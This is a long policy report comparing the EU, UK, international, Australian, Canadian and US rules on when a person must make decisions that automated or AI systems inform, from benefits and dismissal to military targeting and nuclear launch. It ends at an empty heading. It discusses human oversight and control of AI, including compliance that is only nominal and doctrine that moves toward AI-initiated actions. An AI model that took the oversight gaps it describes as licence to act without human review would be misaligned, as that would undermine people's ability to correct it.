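In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would allow organisations to make such decisions, but only in the three situations that the law already allows. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that this would abandon the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also criticised the shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

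The two groups campaign on these issues, and the change is smaller than their objections suggest. "You may do this only if" and "you may not do this unless" allow the same conduct. The wording matters in doubtful cases, because a court has more reason to read the exceptions narrowly when it starts from a prohibition than when it starts from a permission. The Court of Justice read them narrowly when it worried about gaps in protection.

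A less conspicuous change to the contract exception could matter more. The regulators' guidelines treat automation as unnecessary for a contract if an effective and less intrusive method exists. A bank that could easily have an employee read the application would therefore struggle to justify leaving the decision to software. Under the Commission's wording, it would no longer matter whether the bank could have reached the decision another way.

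National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, and their drafts have differed over Article 22. An early draft appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, a move EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In May a draft from the Council of the EU (2026) again contained an amendment to the article. It restored the familiar right not to be subject to automated decisions, but an accompanying recital still allowed an organisation to automate a contract decision that a human could also make. That draft was not final, and by June governments had discussed five compromise texts, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

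The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the Council had agreed its negotiating position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin only after its members agree their own position. Until the two institutions adopt a common text, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still apply. A wider contract exception would mostly help businesses such as lenders and insurers. It would make little difference to a disability applicant, whose claim does not depend on a contract.

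### What the AI Act requires people to be able to do

The AI Act sets rules for AI systems, whereas the GDPR sets rules for decisions about people. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, lenders use to assess creditworthiness, and employers use to hire or dismiss people. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the disability example, a software company could be the provider and the benefits agency would be the deployer.

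Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that fit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. The provider must enable the overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation, decide not to use the system, and halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

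An official can have all of these abilities without using them. A company could supply a screen that shows the evidence behind each recommendation, warns against relying on it too readily and has a prominent override button. That design might fully satisfy Article 14, but the article would not require an official to open any file before the refusal letters went out. An agency could therefore comply with people "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", in the terms introduced earlier.

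Another paragraph of Article 14 supports this reading. It covers systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, for example by matching a face on a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The drafters evidently knew how to require human confirmation before an organisation acts, but this is the only case in which Article 14 requires it.

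Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This nearly describes meaningful human involvement, but it doesn't mention time. A court might treat a manageable workload as part of "necessary support", though the Act sets no limit on the number of cases. An agency could train its official well, give her full authority to override the system, assign her 140 files a day, and still argue that it had complied.

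The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not, because it applies even when the system only assists an official who properly makes the decision herself.

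Article 86 allows a person affected by a decision to request a clear and meaningful explanation if the deployer based it on the output of one of the listed high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also applies when software did not decide alone, so the disability applicant could ask what part the system played even if an official had studied her file. The article does not entitle her to a new decision, so she would have to take the explanation to a tribunal or use another legal route to get the benefit.

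The EU has postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26, which were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. Digital Policy Alert records a provisional agreement between the Parliament and the Council on 7 May 2026, and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the adoption of the AI part of the package to 29 June. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, credit and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

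Public agencies may have even longer to comply. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2030 to bring into compliance high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began. In the meantime, an applicant who wants a human to review her case relies mainly on the GDPR and ordinary administrative law.

### The United Kingdom's safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have applied since February 2026. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, a definition that EU regulators give in guidance. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

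Writing the test into law makes a token signature harder to defend. But the Act lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful. A minister could use this power to rule out three-minute reviews or to declare them sufficient.

The larger change is that a British organisation can now base most automated decisions on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, rather than only on the three exceptions. A British lender can therefore automate loan refusals more easily than a German one. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. An agency that lets software make decisions from medical records still needs explicit consent or a combination of legal grounds that includes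 a substantial public interest.

Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefits decisions that would otherwise fall to an official, as long as an official is responsible for the computer's operation. This requirement gives the official authority over the system but not over individual cases. A claimant who is refused can ask the department to reconsider and can then appeal to an independent tribunal.

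### An international treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. It places duties on the states that join, and each state chooses the laws it will use to meet them.

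Each state must ensure adequate transparency and oversight for AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Where a system may significantly affect human rights, people must receive enough information to contest decisions that the system made or "substantially informed", and must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. Unlike the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, this wording also covers decisions made with human involvement, so an applicant could challenge the software's part in a refusal without first proving that the official had simply approved its output.

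The convention is less specific about who must decide. Its explanatory report suggests human review, before or after a decision, as one possible safeguard. A state that let software refuse benefits and gave applicants a hearing before a person afterwards could therefore comply. The convention fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each state choose how to address the risks from other private companies. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

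### Australia's guidance, and a letter that decided nothing

Australia has no general equivalent of Article 22 and relies largely on official guidance. The Administrative Review Council, which advised the federal government, concluded in *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making* (2004) that automated systems should generally make decisions only where no discretion is involved. Under that principle, a person would have to apply the word "reliably" in the disability rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for agencies builds on the Council's principles. The government's *Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government* also requires agencies to designate officials who are accountable for the use of AI, though not necessarily for each decision.

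Some Australian statutes use a legal fiction to attribute a computer's decisions to a person. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department can arrange for a computer program to make decisions, which the law then treats as the department head's own. This gives an applicant a decision she can appeal and a person who is legally responsible for it, even though that person has never heard of her.

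*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows why the fiction is useful. The Australian tax office sent a taxpayer a computer-generated letter offering to settle his debt for a lump sum that appeared to include the interest. He paid, and the office then demanded more interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that the letter did not record a decision about the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The third objected that the law must take account of how technology changes the way agencies make decisions.

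In this case, the citizen could not hold the agency to its own letter because no human had made a decision. A rule that only a human mind can produce a decision may therefore backfire unless the law also covers what happens when software acts on its own. From 10 December 2026, Australia will at least require organisations under its Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with substantial help from computer programs.

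### Canada's requirement for a human final decision

The Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making goes furthest in leaving the decision itself to people. It has applied to federal departments since 2019 and covers both systems that support officials and systems that replace them. Before using one, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels.

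| Level | Likely effect of the decisions | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may decide |
| II | Moderate; likely to be reversible and short-term | The system may decide |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human must make the final decision |

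At Levels III and IV, the department must also specify when people intervene during the process. This partly guards against bringing in a reviewer only at the end. The directive makes a senior official in charge of the programme responsible for compliance at every level, so it covers authority over the system as well as over the case. It also requires departments to give people a meaningful explanation of a decision and tell them how to challenge it.

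These rules fit the view that people should decide when the harm is hard to undo. Refusing someone a disability benefit from Canada's federal pension plan could leave them without an income for months or years, which sounds like Level III. However, the level depends on the questionnaire, which the department fills in about its own system. If the department reports enough measures to reduce risk, the assessment takes 15 per cent off the impact score. A system that scored 55 per cent would then drop from Level III to Level II, where it could decide alone. Good precautions reduce risk without making the loss of an income any easier to reverse. Departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least question the answers.

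The directive is also a government policy, not a statute. It binds federal departments but not provinces or private companies, and an applicant would normally challenge a refusal under general administrative law. It requires employees to have enough training to review and explain the system's results, but even at Level IV it sets no minimum time for the human decision-maker to spend on a case.

### The four tests applied

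Of the six regimes, only Canada's has a general rule that a person must make the final decision in serious cases, and none guarantees that person enough time to decide. Most of the other protections apply only after a refusal, and the applicant has to ask for them. The table shows what each set of rules requires by itself; national appeal rights may add more.

| Regime | Named decider | Can depart from the output | Affected person can challenge | Body can require an explanation and impose consequences |
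|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No; the organisation is responsible | Yes, for the person who intervenes on request | Yes, if software alone decided | Yes, regulators and courts, mainly over the organisation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 | No; the deployer assigns overseers, who need not decide cases | Yes, but they need not review each case | Can obtain an explanation; changing the result depends on other law | Yes, over providers and deployers once the duties apply |
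| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No | Yes, for the person who intervenes on request | Yes, if there was no meaningful human involvement | Yes, the regulator and courts, mainly over the organisation |
| Council of Europe convention | No; left to each state | Left to each state | Yes, including decisions that AI substantially informed | States must provide a complaints route; they choose the consequences |
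| Australia, official guidance | Accountable officials for AI use; some statutes treat a computer's decision as the department head's | Advised where a decision involves discretion | Through ordinary review and appeal | Through courts, tribunals and the Ombudsman; the guidance itself is not law |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A human decider at Levels III and IV, though the applicant need not learn the name | Yes at Levels III and IV, with no minimum time | The department must explain the available routes | The government can discipline departments; courts can review decisions |

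## Which decisions does United States law reserve for a person?

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR, and its federal government has no rule like Canada's that leaves the most serious decisions to a person. Congress, federal agencies, courts and state legislatures have dealt with different kinds of decisions one at a time. Whether a person must decide therefore depends on the kind of decision, the state, and sometimes who funds the insurance.

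### Firing and discipline

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. Employers may still use such software to monitor and rank their staff, but the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets two limits on what they may do with the results.

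An employer may not rely "solely" on a system to discipline or fire an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. If a reviewer learns from her file that she was on protected leave, the employer cannot fire her based on that output.

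The safeguard works in this example because the file contains the explanation. But the law lets the reviewer use either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel records and witness interviews. If nobody had recorded the employee's leave, a reviewer who looked only at the timecards would corroborate the mistake. The bill still required an independent investigation in June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026).

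Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. A comparison with the text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) shows what changed.

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions that need human review | Discipline, termination and deactivation of an account | Discipline and termination |
| Notice before use | Yes, for most employment decisions | None |
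| Reviewer's task | Review the output and any other relevant information | Corroborate the decision from the system's data or other evidence |
| If the review contradicts the output | No stated consequence | The employer may not use the output |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of the last 12 months | A meaningful, objective description |

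The governor objected in his veto message to notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and to the restriction on customer ratings. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) reports that he also thought forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency partly covered the problem. Those rules apply to larger businesses and give people rights when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids these rules if it has a human reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This standard comes closer to meaningful human involvement than SB 947 does, and SB 947 leaves the privacy rules in force.

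SB 947 requires an employer that relied primarily on software to give the employee a written notice naming a human contact, but it gives the employee no right to appeal. Earlier versions would have let workers sue (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). The final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out that the law does not define "primarily". An employer who decides that software was only a secondary factor need not send the notice, and the employee may never learn that software was involved. If a prosecutor proves in court that the employer used a system, the employer must show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But this clause refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, so an employer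 could argue that the burden of proof does not shift in a case about dismissal. "Deactivation" seems to be left over from drafts that covered gig workers, whose protections lawmakers removed, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

### Refusing medical care

California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, is stricter about who decides in utilization review, the process by which health insurers check whether care is medically necessary before or after they agree to pay for it. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 1120*, 2024), also requires the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

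AI may still help with the review, as long as it uses the patient's own clinical information and does not rely solely on group data. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. The law doesn't clearly forbid software to approve care, since the restrictions on who may decide apply to refusals and changes. This distinction makes sense because patients rarely need protection from an approval.

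California's law applies when an insurer bases a refusal "in whole or in part" on medical necessity. That phrase describes the reason for the refusal, not how much the software contributed to it, so a clinician may read an AI system's recommendation and agree with it. A 2025 Texas law instead bars a company that reviews insurance claims from using an automated system to make, "wholly or partly", an adverse determination. A court could read this as forbidding an AI recommendation that a Californian insurer might lawfully use.

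When an insurer refuses care, it must give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. Few rules on automated decisions, in America or elsewhere, identify the decision-maker so clearly. The patient can file a grievance and seek an independent medical review, and the regulator can fine the insurer for each failure. The law sets deadlines for decisions, usually five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, but it sets no minimum time for reading the file.

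SB 1120 does not control Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people over 65. Federal law overrides most state rules for those plans, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets the standards. In a memo about rules that took effect in 2024, CMS explained that insurers must judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, including the physician's recommendations and clinical notes. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long someone will need nursing care after leaving hospital, but CMS guidance, which Dobson quotes, bars it from ending the care on that prediction alone.

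When a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses care on grounds of medical necessity, a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review the refusal, as Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* notes. That review may require less of the professional than making the decision would. Patients suing UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, allege that its software overrode doctors. Ziegler (2026), in *AI-Generated Denials*, argues that patients need more information about refusals and better access to appeals. Patients can already appeal, but the decision may come too late if they have already left the nursing home.

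CMS has recently moved away from further restrictions. Its final rule for 2026 left out proposals to ban discrimination by AI in prior authorisation decisions and to require more detailed reporting of refusals, according to Georgetown CHIR's *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*. The 2027 rule then dropped another report on prior authorisation (APTA, *CMS Finalizes 2027 Medicare Advantage Rule*, 2026). Insurers must still consider the individual patient, but outsiders will have less evidence of whether they do.

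### Sentencing after *Loomis*

Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. He scored high on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not test the scores because the company kept the formula secret.

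In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges use such scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. They may consider it when judging whether he can live safely under supervision in the community, but it must not be the deciding factor, and they must explain what else supports the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also include warnings that the company conceals its method, that the score describes a group, not the individual, and that some studies have found that such tools may rate minority offenders too high.

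The court was satisfied partly because the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That may well be true, but no one else can check it, and perhaps the judge cannot either. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely on" it. An appeals court can look for independent reasons in the record, but it cannot see which of them influenced the judge.

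The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts. That same year, the Kansas Court of Appeals ruled in *State v. Walls* that a court had violated a man's right to due process by using a risk assessment to set his probation conditions without letting him see it in full. Idaho went further in 2019 by opening to public inspection the data and records behind tools that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Both changes help defendants dispute their scores, whereas the warnings in *Loomis* are mainly meant to make judges careful.

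A 2025 Virginia law requires the judicial officer or other person in charge to make decisions about matters such as detention, sentencing and parole, and forbids any such decision without a human decision-maker. Courts may use AI recommendations, and defendants may challenge them as existing law allows.

### Federal agencies

The most useful rules for someone claiming a disability benefit from the US Social Security Administration were not written with AI in mind. The Social Security Act requires the agency to make every reasonable effort to have a qualified physician, psychiatrist or psychologist complete the medical part of the review before first deciding a claim. If the agency refuses the claim, it must discuss the evidence and give its reasons in understandable language, and the claimant can ask for a hearing. Software could organise the records or draft the letter, but greater accuracy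 alone would not allow it to replace the doctor.

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets stricter conditions for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system would qualify if an agency relied on its recommendation to refuse someone a disability benefit. The agency must test the system, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and ensure suitable human oversight. It must also give the people affected access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

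Under the memorandum, an AI system could make the original decision to refuse the claim, provided that other law allowed it and an official would review the refusal if the claimant complained. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the memorandum's conditions in some circumstances. In the 2024 guidance that the memorandum replaced, the White House had asked agencies to let people opt out of some AI decisions in favour of a human, where practicable. The memorandum drops this request. Both documents are White House instructions to agencies, so a claimant who wants a court to overturn a refusal will normally need to rely on a statute or the Constitution.

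### State agencies

Legislatures in four states understand human oversight of their own agencies differently. Montana's House Bill 178 (2025) comes closest to requiring it in individual cases. When a government body uses AI to produce a decision or recommendation that could affect someone's rights, duties or privileges, a person in an appropriate position of responsibility must review it. The law lets the agency decide how thorough the review should be.

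Kentucky's Senate Bill 4 (2025) relies more on disclosure. Departments must tell the public when they use generative or high-risk AI to make decisions about individuals or businesses. An applicant who knows that software was used can ask about it, but disclosure doesn't put an official in charge of her claim.

Texas and Maryland rely mainly on general standards. Texas's Senate Bill 1964 (2025) applies special scrutiny to systems that make a consequential decision or are a controlling factor in one, and requires a code of ethics for public bodies that covers human oversight and redress. Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (2024) requires agencies to list and assess their high-risk systems and follow policies set by the state's technology department. These laws give officials authority over the systems, but anyone's authority over an individual applicant's case depends on policies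 that the state can change without a vote in the legislature.

### Which wordings would a signature satisfy?

Suppose a legislature used these wordings in a law on disability benefits. An AI system recommends refusing a claim, and the official has three minutes to decide. She might sign without opening the file, or she might use the time to check that the form contains what the system reported.

| Wording | Borrowed from | Signature alone | Three-minute check |
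|---|---|---|---|
| The agency may not rely "solely" on the system | SB 947 | Arguably fails, because the agency relied on nothing else | Probably passes if she considers anything beyond the output |
| If the agency relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision | SB 947 | Fails | Can pass if the form matches the output |
| A qualified professional must make the determination by reviewing listed evidence | SB 1120 | Fails | Passes only if she considers all the listed evidence |
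| A person must make the final decision | Virginia's law and Canada's directive | Probably passes on a literal reading | Passes |

An agency could satisfy the last wording most easily, even though it sounds the strongest. It specifies who has formal authority but not what that official must do before using it. A court might examine what the official did before signing, as European regulators do, but the wording doesn't require it to. "Solely" and "primarily" instead limit how much weight the agency gives the software, which is difficult to measure when the official and the system agree.

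SB 1120's wording does the most to give the official authority she can use in practice, because it describes the work she must do. It would lead her to read the consultant's report, which might show her what the form leaves out about the applicant's walking. If she only corroborated the form, she would miss this, because everything on the form is correct. Even this wording wouldn't make her telephone the applicant, and an agency could break the rule unnoticed by giving her more files than she has time to review. To detect that, an auditor would need records of which documents she opened and for how long.

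### Could federal law override the states?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directing officials to propose a national framework for Congress to enact. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general ban on state AI laws since.

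The order told officials not to propose overriding state laws on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. If Congress followed that approach, Montana could keep its human-review rule for public agencies, but California might no longer be able to apply SB 947 to private employers. Opponents of state regulation object to the cost of following fifty sets of rules, a fair concern for a company that uses one personnel system nationwide. But if a national law overrode SB 947 without itself requiring human review, it would remove that safeguard as well as the differences between states.

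Federal law already creates gaps in these protections. SB 947 exempts some uses of software that federal law or contracts require in aircraft development and defence work. SB 1120 applies to plans in Medi-Cal, California's health programme for people on low incomes, only if the state gets any federal approval it needs and does not endanger federal funding. A federal statute on employee benefits also largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. Two patients with the same illness in the same Californian hospital can therefore have different rights. If a patient has insurance that the state regulates, a clinician must make any decision to refuse her care as medically unnecessary, but if her employer funds her plan, federal rules require the plan to consult a health professional about such a refusal only when she appeals.

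## Who must decide on the use of military force?

Someone killed by an air strike cannot appeal the decision, so the law of war places duties on the people who decide to attack that they must meet beforehand.

### Duties on people

As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and not to attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* likewise holds that the rules on attacks bind people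 and not weapons.

When a military considers striking a missile launcher beside a block of flats, software can estimate how many residents are at home and how far the blast will reach. But there is no agreed way to weigh destroying the launcher against harming the residents, so someone has to judge whether the harm would be excessive. That judgment may depend on whether the launcher is about to fire or has run out of missiles.

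An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. That person may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, so she has to make her judgement earlier and with less information. She can foresee fairly well what a warship's defensive gun will hit if she switches it on for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea. But if she sends a drone to search a city for a day, she has to judge attacks in circumstances that have not yet arisen.

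Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for crimes their forces commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable if she had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one. If a drone attacks a wedding after misidentifying it as a military convoy, prosecutors would usually have to show that the commander herself intended an unlawful attack or, in some legal systems, recklessly accepted the risk. A court would probably acquit a commander who relied in good faith on a weapon that had passed its tests.

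The same is often true when a pilot makes an honest mistake, so autonomous weapons did not create this gap. They may widen it, because more people contribute to each strike and each knows less about it. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, coalitions face a further difficulty because allies apply three different policy standards to the same body of law and an officer may have only seconds to authorise a strike.

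### Meaningful control and appropriate judgement

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Governments have never agreed on a definition, but supporters generally mean that a person understands the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee the effects of an attack, and can intervene in time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed limits on the types of target a weapon may attack, the area it may cover and how long it may operate. An investigator could check whether a weapon stayed within those limits more easily than whether its operator understood enough.

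The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats argued in a 2018 working paper for the UN talks that no single level suits every situation. Under the directive's standard, a person can exercise all the necessary judgement before activating the weapon, without controlling it afterwards.

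Many supporters of either standard would accept a warship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, since nobody has time to approve each shot, but they would disagree about a drone that searches a town for armed men. The ICRC would prohibit the drone because it targets people. The US Department of War's directive would allow it if senior officials approved it before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive their review for an urgent military need. The department also requires people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to use appropriate care.

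The directive does not cover cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons, so it seems to exclude software that only proposes targets to a pilot, even though such software may strongly influence whom the pilot kills. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, which relays a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. The article does not specify how many people shared the work, so it is unclear whether anyone could check the targets properly.

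The current directive dates from January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, but RTVI reports that no new version had appeared by the end of September. None appears to have come out by early December either.

Other Pentagon documents suggest which way the revision may go. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine that the military revised in April. The doctrine envisages moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true because the official was describing current practice rather than the future systems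 envisaged in the doctrine. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and other unmanned systems is due to begin operating by October 2027.

An "appropriate" level of judgement also depends on someone inside the Pentagon checking what is appropriate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the office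 that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

Congress has considered putting part of the policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would restrict the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons. The bill would make that phrase binding but does not explain what the judgement involves.

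### Nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement is a political promise that does not define control or provide for inspections.

It covers the decision to use the weapons but not the software that might warn a president of an attack. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, partly because it showed so few of them. If software had combined the satellite data with other signals into a single high-confidence estimate, his superiors could still have made the decision themselves, but they would have had much less reason to doubt the warning.

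Similarly, the US defence act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". A stricter bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act (2023), would have barred federal spending on launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but it did not become law. Neither text changes the president's sole authority to order a launch, so it is clear who decides, but there may be no forum that could hold the president to account in time.

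Verifying the promise between states would be hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot see from outside whether a launch order passes through software. No nuclear power is likely to open its command system to a rival who might learn how to disable it, and a software update could make any inspection out of date. States could publish their procedures, let the other side's officers observe exercises, or demonstrate physical controls such as launch keys that two people must turn. These measures would make cheating harder, but they could not prove that the people turning the keys had reliable information. Compliance with the American statute is easier to check, because members of Congress and auditors with security clearance can examine their own country's systems.

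### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. According to the *Washington Post* account in RTVI, American and Russian diplomats weakened the text over about 15 hours at the end of the group's September session. They removed requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable, and that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike. The account relies on three unnamed people who knew about the closed talks, and neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

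Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference begin negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, even though Ukraine relies heavily on drones against Russia. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its narrow definition excluded any weapon that people could still switch off.

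The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

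Some observers and former military officers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Governments negotiated treaties this way on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Many countries joined both treaties, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The same could happen with a treaty on autonomous weapons, leaving the countries most able to build them under no new obligation.

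### Anthropic and the Pentagon

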